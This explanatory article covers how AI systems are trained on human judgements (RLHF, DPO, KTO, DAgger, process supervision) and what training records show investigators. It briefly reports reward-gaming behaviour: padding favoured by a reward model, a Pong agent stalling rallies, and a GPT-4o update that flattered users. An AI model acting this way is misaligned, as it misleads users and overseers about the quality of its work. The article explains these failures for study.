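# Training AI Systems on Human Judgements of Right and Wrong Decisions, and the Records This Leaves

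## What it means to train a system on human judgements

In assisted training, people judge decisions as right or wrong, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from their judgements. They may judge the system's own decisions or examples collected for the purpose. The judgements can go into a file, with notes on who made them and under what instructions, and an investigator can consult it later if the finished system does something unexpected. How much the investigator can learn from the file depends a good deal on what they want to explain.

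"Assisted training" is a descriptive name. Researchers more often write of human-in-the-loop machine learning, human-guided training or learning from human feedback, terms that differ slightly in meaning. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) object that people use "human in the loop" for two opposite arrangements. In one, a program chooses videos for viewers and people correct its choices, but the program still decides. In the other, a physician prescribes a steroid, a program flags that the patient has diabetes, and the physician decides. Natarajan and colleagues would keep "human in the loop" for the first arrangement and call the second "AI in the loop". "Assisted training" means that human judgements went into making the system, regardless of who makes the final decision once it is running.

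"Human-guided training" is a narrower term than "assisted training" as used here. *Taking Training Seriously* (Coglianese and Crum, 2024) uses it for training in which experts supply something beyond the right answers, such as where a radiologist looked on a scan. The paper calls training "data-only" if the system learned only from correctly sorted scans. Both kinds count as assisted training here, because in both a person said what the right decision was.

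### Decision systems, models and labels

A decision system is a program that takes in facts about a case and returns a decision. Programmers used to write the rules by hand, in the form "if the receipt is missing, refuse". Coglianese and Crum describe that work as exhausting and the resulting programs as fragile, since a slight change in the input could make a program useless. However, anyone who can read such a program can find the line that produced a decision.

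Many current AI systems contain a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers from data. A very small model may have three parameters, while a large language model has billions. Nobody writes the rules that a model follows, and nobody can find them just by reading its parameters.

A label is one recorded human judgement on one decision, answer or step. The person who gives it is a labeller, also called an annotator or rater in many papers. In supervised learning, the training procedure uses a large number of labelled examples to adjust the model's parameters until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, contrasts this with unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in data to sort it into groups and pick out anomalies.

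Reinforcement learning instead works by trial and error, guided by a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat can turn the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the part of a system that chooses an action in a given situation, is random at first, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards actions that earned reward, and the thermostat settles into heating the room when it is cold. Throughout, it receives only the numerical reward and is never told which action was right.

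A thermometer and a one-line formula are enough to produce the thermostat's reward, but no instrument measures whether an answer is tactful or a summary is fair. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback "replaces hand-written reward functions with learned preference models". A preference model, more often called a reward model, is a second model that developers train on labels to predict how people would score a decision.

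Human judgements have been used in training since at least the late 1950s, when Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron corrected itself against examples that people had sorted. Half a century later, more than 49,000 online workers labelled the 3.2 million pictures behind ImageNet, an image recognition database. Human judgements entered reinforcement learning through systems such as TAMER, in which a person rated an agent's actions as it went along, and a 2017 project by Christiano and colleagues, in which people picked the better of two stretches of play in Atari games. OpenAI then used this method for InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, in 2022, and for ChatGPT soon afterwards.

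### From every decision labelled to none

Training methods differ in how much of the judging people do, and assisted training covers most of the range. Autonomous learning is at the far end, where the learning signal comes from self-play, an automatic checker or another model, and no human judges individual decisions. The word "autonomous" describes only how the system learned, not how it is used, since a system trained entirely on human labels may later work unsupervised and one trained by self-play may only offer advice.

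In the simplest case, a person has labelled every example in the training data. This is expensive, so much of the research on labelling is about needing fewer labels. In active learning, the system sends only the cases it is least certain about to a person, known in the literature as an "oracle". Natarajan and colleagues object that this treats people as labelling machines. Labels gathered this way also cluster around the cases the system found hard, so the record they leave may contain little about those it handled with confidence.

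Some systems learn from both a person and their environment. *CueLearner* (2025), a paper on trainers who indicate how an action should change instead of demonstrating the best one, notes that a reward from the environment reduces the amount of human input that training needs, and that using a trainer's input directly can be inefficient. A common remedy is to train an auxiliary policy that imitates the trainer and can take the trainer's place in situations the trainer never saw. Part of the guidance is then a model's estimate of what a human would have advised.

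Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the same substitution on a large scale. Lambert gives the figures for InstructGPT. Its developers first trained a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers, most of which people had written. They then trained a reward model on human comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts (the texts that users give the model). Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to score higher. No labeller needs to have seen any of these rollouts, which are the complete attempts that a system generates and is scored on during reinforcement learning. The labels affected the scores only through the reward model, which matters a great deal to anyone who later tries to connect a particular answer with a particular label.

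A developer can also have a model do the comparing. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model chooses which of two answers fits them better. Humans set the standard but judge no individual answer, so this stage belongs with autonomous learning. Cost is a strong reason to use a model for this. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. In the most autonomous methods, a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or a game-playing system learns from matches against itself.

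A single system can combine methods from several points on this line. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for its reasoning, was trained at length on problems with checkable answers, then went through a further round that mixed such problems with reward models for general preferences. Developers also still use human labelling in the newest systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists data generated by other models among the training material and a written constitution as the source of the values it aimed for. It also describes paid workers who help to improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas AI judgements are consistent but carry biases that spread through the whole data set. Lambert also concedes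 that nobody has properly studied whether human data give developers finer control over a finished product. The companies' continued spending on human data suggests that they might, but does not prove it.

### The expense-claims example

Take an invented firm that wants a program to approve or refuse its employees' expense claims. A real system would use dozens of facts about each claim. This one uses two, which is few enough to follow every step by hand:

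- whether the receipt is missing;
- whether the amount is over 500 (the currency does not matter).

Each fact is either yes or no, so the system can distinguish only four kinds of claim. Its input doesn't include the claimant's name or the purpose of the trip, and it can't distinguish a claim for 501 from one for 5,000.

Someone in the firm's finance department goes through old claims and marks whether approving each one was right or wrong. For claims the firm refused, they mark whether approval would have been right. These marks are the labels, and the firm trains its model on them together with the two facts about each claim.

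A label of this sort does not record the labeller's reason, so different objections can produce the same label. Suppose a claim for 740 has no receipt, and a labeller marks approving it as wrong. The labeller may have objected to the missing receipt, the amount, or both. Or the labeller may have noticed that the hotel was in a town where the firm does no business, a fact the system has no access to.

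Once the system is running, the firm has two sets of documents that are easy to confuse. The training record contains the stored labels, labeller details, instructions, data versions and training settings the firm used to make the model. The operating log lists what the finished system did in use, for example that on a certain day it refused a claim that had a receipt and was over 500. An auditor can confirm the refusal from the log, but has to look elsewhere to find out how the model came to treat such claims that way. The training record is the obvious place to start.

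The firm is at the fully assisted end of the line because every old claim has a label. If its staff labelled only one claim in ten and a reward model scored the rest, the firm would move away from that end. It would reach the other end if it dropped the labellers and rewarded the system whenever accounting software accepted the result.

### Three questions behind "why?"

An employee submits a claim for 620 with a receipt, the system refuses it, and the employee asks why. Any answer is an after-the-fact explanation, which is an account of why the system made a decision, given afterwards. The employee could be asking any of three separate questions.

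The auditor can look up what the system was taught. The training record may show that one labeller, following written instructions to be strict about large amounts, marked approval as wrong for forty claims of exactly the kind under review. If the record is complete and nobody has altered it, the auditor has a direct answer, and the firm can act on it by correcting the instructions.

The forty labels may not have caused the refusal. The old claims probably also included many over 500 without receipts, where approval was marked as wrong. A model could learn from those alone that large amounts are bad, and apply that lesson to large claims with receipts. In that case, the system would have refused the employee's claim even without the forty labels. The auditor can test this by retraining without those labels (leave-out retraining), or can estimate statistically how much each training example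 contributed to the refusal (attribution). Both methods require the record, but it doesn't contain their results.

**By what internal process did the system reach the decision?** Suppose the firm trains two models on the same labels. One stores a verdict for each of the four kinds of claim and looks it up. The other adds penalty points for a missing receipt and for a large amount, and refuses any claim whose total is too high. Both may refuse the claim for 620. Their training records would list identical labels, so an auditor would have to examine the model itself to learn which process it used. This is quick when the model uses two facts and has a handful of parameters, but doing it for models with billions of parameters is a research field of its own.

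Guidance from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, draws some of these distinctions. *What goes into an explanation?* separates "data explanations" from "rationale explanations". A data explanation covers where the training data came from, who helped choose them, how they were labelled, and which facts about a person went into a particular decision. A rationale explanation covers how the parts of a model turned those facts into a result. The guidance has six types of explanation, and none specifically covers whether particular training examples caused a particular decision. An organisation could follow the guidance carefully and still leave the employee unsure whether the strict labeller influenced the refusal.

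The thesis to test is that a record of labels shows directly what a system was taught, sometimes helps to establish whether the teaching caused a decision, and does not reveal the system's internal process. Coglianese and Crum are more hopeful about human involvement in training. They point to research in which expert guidance made models easier to interpret, and they expect good documentation of such guidance to ease regulatory approval. However, the research they cite mostly concerns training that incorporates extra information about how experts look at images. It is evidence that a certain kind of teaching can produce a more intelligible model, but not that a model can be explained by reading its stored labels. Coglianese and Crum are themselves cautious about causes. They write that a radiologist's errors will pass into a model that learns from the radiologist, and that it may then be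 hard to determine whether a given mistake came from the human data or from the AI.

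## How a human judgement changes the model

A label affects a model only when a training procedure uses it to update the model's parameters. Some procedures train the decision-making model directly on the labels. Others use the labels to train a second model, which then scores the first model's work. The procedure determines how much an investigator can later infer from the stored labels.

### Right-or-wrong marks on past cases

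The expense-claims system is small enough to train by hand. Its model has three parameters: a weight for a missing receipt, a weight for an amount over 500, and a bias that counts towards every claim. To score a claim, the model takes the bias and adds the weight of each fact that is true. The logistic function then converts the score into a predicted chance that approval is right:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

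A score of 0 gives a chance of 0.50, a score of 1 gives 0.73 and a score of −1 gives 0.27.

Training also needs a measure of how far a prediction is from the label. This is usually cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label the person chose. The loss is 0.01 if that probability was 0.99, 0.69 if it was 0.50, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one.

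Suppose all three parameters start at zero, and the first claim has no receipt and is under 500. The model predicts a 0.50 chance that approval is right. The labeller has marked approval as wrong, which counts as 0 (right would count as 1). Gradient descent, the standard update, moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In this model, it multiplies the error (the prediction minus the label) by the step size and subtracts the result from the bias and from the weight of each fact that is true of the claim. The error is 0.50 and the step size is 1, so the bias and the missing-receipt weight both fall to −0.50. The weight for large amounts stays at zero because the claim is under 500. The claim now scores −1, and the predicted chance that approval is right has fallen to 0.27.

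Because the bias counts towards every claim, the label has also changed the predictions for three kinds of claim that nobody has marked yet:

| Claim | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| No receipt, under 500 (the labelled claim) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| No receipt, over 500 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Receipt, under 500 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Receipt, over 500 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

If the system refuses any claim with a chance below 0.50, it will now refuse everything.

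More labels would correct this, but they also make the effect of the first one harder to see. If the next label marks approval of a small claim with a receipt as right, the same calculation raises the bias to 0.12 and the chance of approving that claim to 0.53. It also raises the chance of approving the small claim without a receipt from 0.27 to 0.41, although nobody has reconsidered that claim. If the two labels arrive in the opposite order, the small claim with a receipt ends with a 0.47 chance of approval and the system refuses it, even though the file contains the same labels. In a model this simple, repeated passes through the labels would bring both versions to the same decisions, but this is not guaranteed for large neural networks.

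The parameters hold a running total of the changes made by all the labels, but no record of what each label contributed. An auditor can repeat the calculation to see how each label changed the parameters, but needs the order of the labels, the step size and the starting values as well as the labels themselves.

Developers use the same loss to train language models on example answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) write the loss for a whole answer as the sum, over its tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. Someone who writes a 200-token answer has in effect supplied 200 labels, most of them without thinking about it, and incidental wording counts as much as the words that give the advice.

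The method treats every label as correct. The update grows with the gap between the model's prediction and the label, so a misclick on a case the model already handles well produces an unusually large change in the wrong direction.

### Live marks on an agent's actions

The firm's archive of claims is complete before training starts, but in live training a person watches an agent and marks its actions as they happen. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. The program learns to predict the mark the trainer would give each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted mark. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes a version in which each mark is −1, 0 or 1, and the program learns from the error, which is the actual mark minus the predicted one.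 Unlike the thermostat, TAMER doesn't add up rewards over time, because it assumes the trainer has already taken later consequences into account.

It is often unclear which action a mark refers to, because people need time to react and may prefer to wait and see how things turn out. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues had people train a neural network to play an Atari bowling game that ran at about 20 frames a second. Their program applied each mark to everything the agent had done between 4 and 0.2 seconds earlier, or about 76 decisions at that speed. People gave a new mark only about once in 25 steps, so the program stored the marks with the actions they might refer to and reused them every ten steps to update the network again.

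Warnell and colleagues had nine people each spend 15 minutes training an agent to bowl, giving on the order of 1,000 marks per session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up bowling better than their trainers. The training record contains the time of each mark and a list of candidate actions, but not the action the trainer had in mind, so the designers have to guess it, and the guess affects the result. When Warnell and colleagues tried a different assumption about the delay between an action and its mark, the agents did worse, probably because trainers had been waiting for the pins to fall before giving a mark.

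TAMER also assumes that an action in a given situation deserves the same mark whenever it occurs. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing some green squares. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The workers judged it by whether the dog had improved. Those who had seen a bad dog gave the first step an average of +9.8, those who had seen a passable dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good one gave it −10.8.

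MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this result. COACH treats a mark as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average. The update is simple:

change in parameters = step size × mark × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

A positive mark makes the action more likely and a negative mark makes it less likely. If the expense system approves the claim without a receipt and gets a mark of −1, its first COACH update is identical to the cross-entropy step, and the chance of approval falls to 0.27. If the system approves such a claim again and gets another −1, cross-entropy lowers the chance to 0.18 and COACH lowers it to 0.08. The cross-entropy correction shrinks as the prediction approaches the label, whereas with COACH the trainer has to reduce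 the feedback.

TAMER's assumption can fail, as it did with a small wheeled robot. The trainer wanted the robot to stay put whenever it could see a ball, and to drive forward if it could see only a cylinder. After many quick rewards for staying and some for driving, the robot correctly stayed when both objects were in view. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. To use invented numbers, if the rapid rewards had brought TAMER's estimates to 5 for staying and 2 for driving, a single reward of 1 would pull the estimate for staying down towards 1, and driving could then have the higher estimate. Under COACH, any positive mark strengthens the action. COACH learned all five behaviours the team tried, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. The evidence is limited because there was only one trainer, who was also one of the paper's authors.

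The dog experiment matters more for the record because a file from it would contain both praise and blame for the same step in the same place. A reader might put the conflict down to careless labelling. To interpret a live mark, an investigator needs to know how the agent was behaving when the trainer gave it, so the developer has to save versions of the policy along with the marks.

### Corrections on situations the learner reaches itself

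An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so it may have to decide cases unlike those its labellers saw. This could happen even with the expense system. If it refuses a claim for 740, the employee may resubmit it as two claims for 370. The archive will contain few such split claims if the firm's human reviewers rarely caused employees to make them.

In behaviour cloning, or plain imitation, a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert at work. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how the program's errors compound. Suppose it errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach, and the task lasts T steps. One error may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it could be wrong for the rest of the task. There are T chances to make that first error,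 and each can lead to up to T steps of errors, so the expected number of extra errors can reach T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this upper limit is 100, which allows for an error at every step.

In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, a program first learns from recordings of an expert doing the task. Then the program does the task itself, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The program adds these corrections to all the earlier data, trains again on the whole set, and repeats the process. In some versions, the expert takes control part of the time in early rounds to avoid wasting effort on correcting a poor learner in hopeless situations.

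For DAgger, the bound on extra cost is uTε plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is now the error rate in situations that the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, u is small. If u is 1, the example above gives an extra cost of 1 plus the constant, instead of 100. If one mistake ruins the whole run, u can be as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears.

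Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With plain imitation, the kart kept falling off however many laps the human expert recorded, because the laps were nearly all alike and none included a recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and never fell after fifteen.

Later theory has weakened the case against plain imitation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that being able to question the expert doesn't help in the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the apparent gap came from how earlier researchers analysed plain imitation. Its total error also grows only in proportion to T if training uses a logarithmic loss (the same kind as cross-entropy), the expert always acts the same way in the same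 situation, and a single policy is used for all time steps. Under these conditions, DAgger can't do better without further assumptions.

Foster and colleagues' result requires that the learner could in principle copy the expert exactly. The kart's controller was a linear formula that read a 25-by-19-pixel image. It could hardly reproduce a human driver, which may be why DAgger helped it so much. They expect interactive methods to have practical benefits that existing theory doesn't capture.

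Researchers have since applied DAgger to language models, often with another model as the teacher instead of a human, which makes the learning autonomous. Li and colleagues trained two small models to fix software bugs, with a larger model supplying the right action at every turn. On a standard set of real bugs, the two models scored 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than models trained with the best alternative method.

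DAgger leaves a richer record than plain imitation. Each entry pairs a situation with the action the expert recommended, and the round it came from shows which version of the learner got into that situation. But few people will label every step, and in robotics they more often watch and take over when they see a need. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, which produced about 40,000 steps under human control. People intervened after progress had stalled for a while, and the quality of the robot's latest move hardly predicted when they would. Their corrections were often worse than a well-trained policy's actions would have been.

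Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method gives a bonus to the moves people made while in control of the robot. It doesn't pass that bonus back to the moves that led up to the takeover, because the robot would then learn to get into situations where a person has to take over. The method raised success rates by 10 to 50 per cent over competing methods. The same findings mean that a takeover in the record marks when someone lost patience, which may be well after the mistake, and that a stretch without a takeover is weak evidence of approval.

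### Comparisons and the reward model

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. A model can't simply copy a comparison, though, so developers need a formula that links comparisons to scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people will choose one over the other:

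chance that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic function again. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%.

To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output with a single number. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the labeller's choice. If two answers both started with a score of 0, their scores could move independently, and the step size were 1, one comparison would raise the winner's score to 0.5 and lower the loser's to −0.5. The gap would then be 1, and the predicted chance of the winner being preferred would rise from 50% to 73%. In a real reward model, all scores depend on the same parameters, so each comparison also shifts the scores of answers that no one has compared.

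Comparisons lose some information that other labels keep. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so the scores show only whether one answer is better than another, not whether either is good. A labeller choosing between two terrible answers leaves the same record as one choosing between two excellent ones. The formula also can't represent people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A 73% chance of choosing A could mean that 73 labellers in 100 firmly prefer it, or that each labeller is unsure and would pick it 73% of the time.

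In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model then scores new answers in place of the labellers. Developers commonly train the language model on these scores with policy gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of each sampled answer according to its score. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call these methods the de facto standard in a growing number of fields.

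A system trained this way is "only as reliable as the reward model itself", as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) put it in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Its scores are most trustworthy for answers similar to those that people compared, and a language model under pressure to score higher will move away from them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

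The setting β controls how strict the penalty is. If training reached its ideal end point, the final probability of each answer would be its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the better one ends at 73% when β is 1, which matches the labellers' preference, and at more than 99.99% when β is 0.1. A system that almost never gives the other answer may therefore have learned from people who only mildly preferred this one. In that case, an investigator would find the cause of its rigidity in the training settings, where β was set low.

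Christiano and colleagues worked out the modern version of the method in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't tell. The program stored the pairs and verdicts in a database, but left out any pair that people said they couldn't compare. It trained several reward models on these verdicts and chose new pairs on which their predictions differed. The robot tasks took about 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500. This was little human effort, but the agent needed a lot of practice, which Warnell and colleagues put at around 10 million steps in a simulator, compared with a few thousand for their bowling agent.

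Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies were very long. The reward model had been trained only on comparisons from the start, and it did not fit the agent's new way of playing.

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so the number of comparisons can be much larger than the number of separate judgements people made. The reinforcement learning included a drift penalty, and in one version the developers mixed in some of the original training text to preserve older skills. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

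When training uses a reward model, the labels affect the final behaviour through the scores the reward model learns to give. Suppose labellers tended to choose longer answers because those were more complete. The reward model might learn to give longer answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning would then produce padding. Yet each label in the file would be a sound judgement about two particular answers, and no labeller would have approved of padding.

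If the developer kept the extra model, investigators can test it by comparing the scores it gives to the padded answer and a concise one. A higher score for the padded answer would suggest that the model had learned to favour padding. If the concise answer scores higher, they should look for the cause elsewhere in training.

### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the ideal end point of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. Rearranging that formula gives the score of an answer in terms of probabilities:

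score = β × log(final probability / starting probability) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two scores, so the shared term cancels out. The resulting formula for the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the probabilities that the language model gives the two answers now and those it gave them at the start. DPO adjusts the language model so that this formula agrees with the labellers' choices. It uses the same loss as a reward model and needs no rollouts during training.

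The record is also simpler to follow, because each update comes from a specific stored comparison between two answers. An investigator who has both the starting and final models can calculate how far training moved the model towards either answer.

A weakness of the method is that it can make both the preferred and rejected answers less likely, because it trains on their relative probability. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.08 and the rejected one to 0.02. The loss falls because the ratio between them has improved, but the model is now less likely to give the answer that the labeller preferred. The 0.10 of probability that the two answers lost has gone to other answers, which may never have appeared in the data. If they didn't, the comparison would have produced new behaviour without containing any trace of it.

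### Single good-or-bad marks

In everyday use, most feedback is on a single answer rather than a pair. A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, just as the firm's finance department marks one approval as right or wrong. In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues published Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method for training on such marks. They named it after two psychologists who found that people value outcomes relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

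KTO uses the same logarithm as DPO, which compares an answer's current probability with its probability at the start of training. KTO compares this logarithm with an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted, instead of with the logarithm for a rival answer. A "good" mark pushes the answer's logarithm above the estimate, and a "bad" mark pushes it below. Developers can weight the two kinds of mark differently, which helps if users complain more often than they praise.

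Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that, in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat methods based on comparisons, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. They made much of their data by splitting comparisons, counting each winner as good and each loser as bad. This conversion is rough, since the losing answer may also be good.

KTO also differs from cross-entropy in how it responds to surprising marks. A cross-entropy update is largest when the prediction is most wrong, while a KTO update is largest near the reference point and shrinks on both sides of it. When β times an answer's distance from the reference point is 5, a mark has about a thirty-eighth of the effect it would have at the reference point. This protects the model from stray clicks, but it also means that a justified "bad" may have little effect on an answer the model has become much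 more likely to give. An investigator who finds that mark in the file shouldn't assume that it had much influence.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are easy to collect in large numbers, but they record little about why a user clicked. The 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users had added a reward signal based on these clicks.

### Marks on each step of a solution

A mark on a finished answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, so for a long piece of reasoning developers can ask labellers to mark every step. Researchers call this process supervision, and they call judging only the final result outcome supervision. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, the best-known set of step labels. It has about 800,000 usable labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, which a model based on GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 mathematics problems.

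Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers showed them the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept mixing in test questions afterwards and removed people whose work got worse.

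The labels trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct. It scores a whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. Lightman and colleagues used these scores to pick the best of many attempts at each problem, and the chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing with this reward model got 72.9% right, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final results and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on the labels, which affected only which of its solutions were chosen. The reward model could choose a solution that contained an error, but the error came from the model that wrote it.

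These figures are not a fully controlled comparison of the two kinds of supervision, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same solutions, and marking each step again gave better results. Human labels would have cost too much for this experiment, so their large reward model supplied the labels instead. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, on easier problems and with less data, had found little difference in final accuracy.

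PRM800K also shows how a collection method can skew a record. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. They estimate that this kind of selection makes each label worth about 2.6 ordinary ones. Because of the selection, only 14% of the labelled solutions end correctly, so anyone who took the file as a fair sample of the model's work would think the model far worse at mathematics than it was.

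Because step labels are expensive, many developers now generate them automatically. Usually, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step is marked correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that this measures whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. A model may recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. If only one continuation in ten would succeed, eight attempts still give the step a 57% chance of being marked correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that "correct" marks are least reliable when they are based on few successful attempts.

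*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the sources of labels by training a reward model on each and testing how well it found the first error in a solution. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Picking the best of 8 answers |
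|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The model trained on human labels was clearly the best at locating errors, with less than a third of the data. It came last at picking answers, although the differences were small and taking the most common answer did better than all three models, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to models often reaching the right answer through faulty steps. A model that judges steps strictly marks such solutions down, so it scores lower on a test that checks only the answer. The human labels covered different problems and solutions from the other two sets, so the source of the labels may not account for the whole gap.

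More recent work has looked for better automatic labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the language-model judge and the sampled continuations agreed about the location of the error. This removed about 60% of the data, yet a model trained on the rest found errors as well as one trained on the judge's full set. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers systems that search for documents before answering, checked 50 of its AI labeller's cases by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels. A stronger AI model also audited the labels. Its agreement with the labeller was close to perfect on final answers but barely above chance on reasoning steps, where the labeller had to judge whether a thought added anything useful.

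A human step label shows an investigator where a person saw the first error, which a mark on a whole answer does not show. If the labeller stopped there, the later steps have no labels. For an automatic label, the record also has to include the name of the model that wrote the continuations and the number of attempts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes such labels as highly sensitive to the choice of model, so the same step could get the opposite label if a stronger model wrote the continuations.

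## Labels that also say why a decision is right or wrong

A label that only marks a decision right or wrong doesn't explain why, so a model can agree with every label while relying on something the labellers never considered. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. A classifier trained on this collection recognised horses very well. The researchers made heat maps of how much each part of a picture contributed to the classifier's answer. In some horse pictures, the contribution was concentrated on a tag in the bottom left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

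To check the heat maps, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, and the classifier's confidence that they contained horses fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". They also tested a neural network that had been trained on other pictures and then on the same labels. Removing the tag hardly changed its output, but it used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that the software added to make pictures square. The team missed this when they inspected heat maps by hand, and found it only with a program that sorts heat maps into groups.

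Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, but *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts that he was responding to his handler's posture and expression. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test pictures often contain the same accidental cues as the training pictures, so ordinary testing tends to miss the effect.

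The expense-claims system could go wrong in the same way. Suppose every large claim in the archive lacked a receipt and every small one had one. A model with a bias of 1 and a weight of −2 for a missing receipt would give the small claims a 0.73 chance of approval and the large ones 0.27. A model that put the −2 on large amounts instead would make identical predictions for the whole archive. But for the employee's claim for 620 with a receipt, the receipt model would give 0.73 and the amount model 0.27. More labels on the same two kinds of claim would never help us choose between the models, but a labeller's note that a claim was rejected "because the receipt is missing" would.

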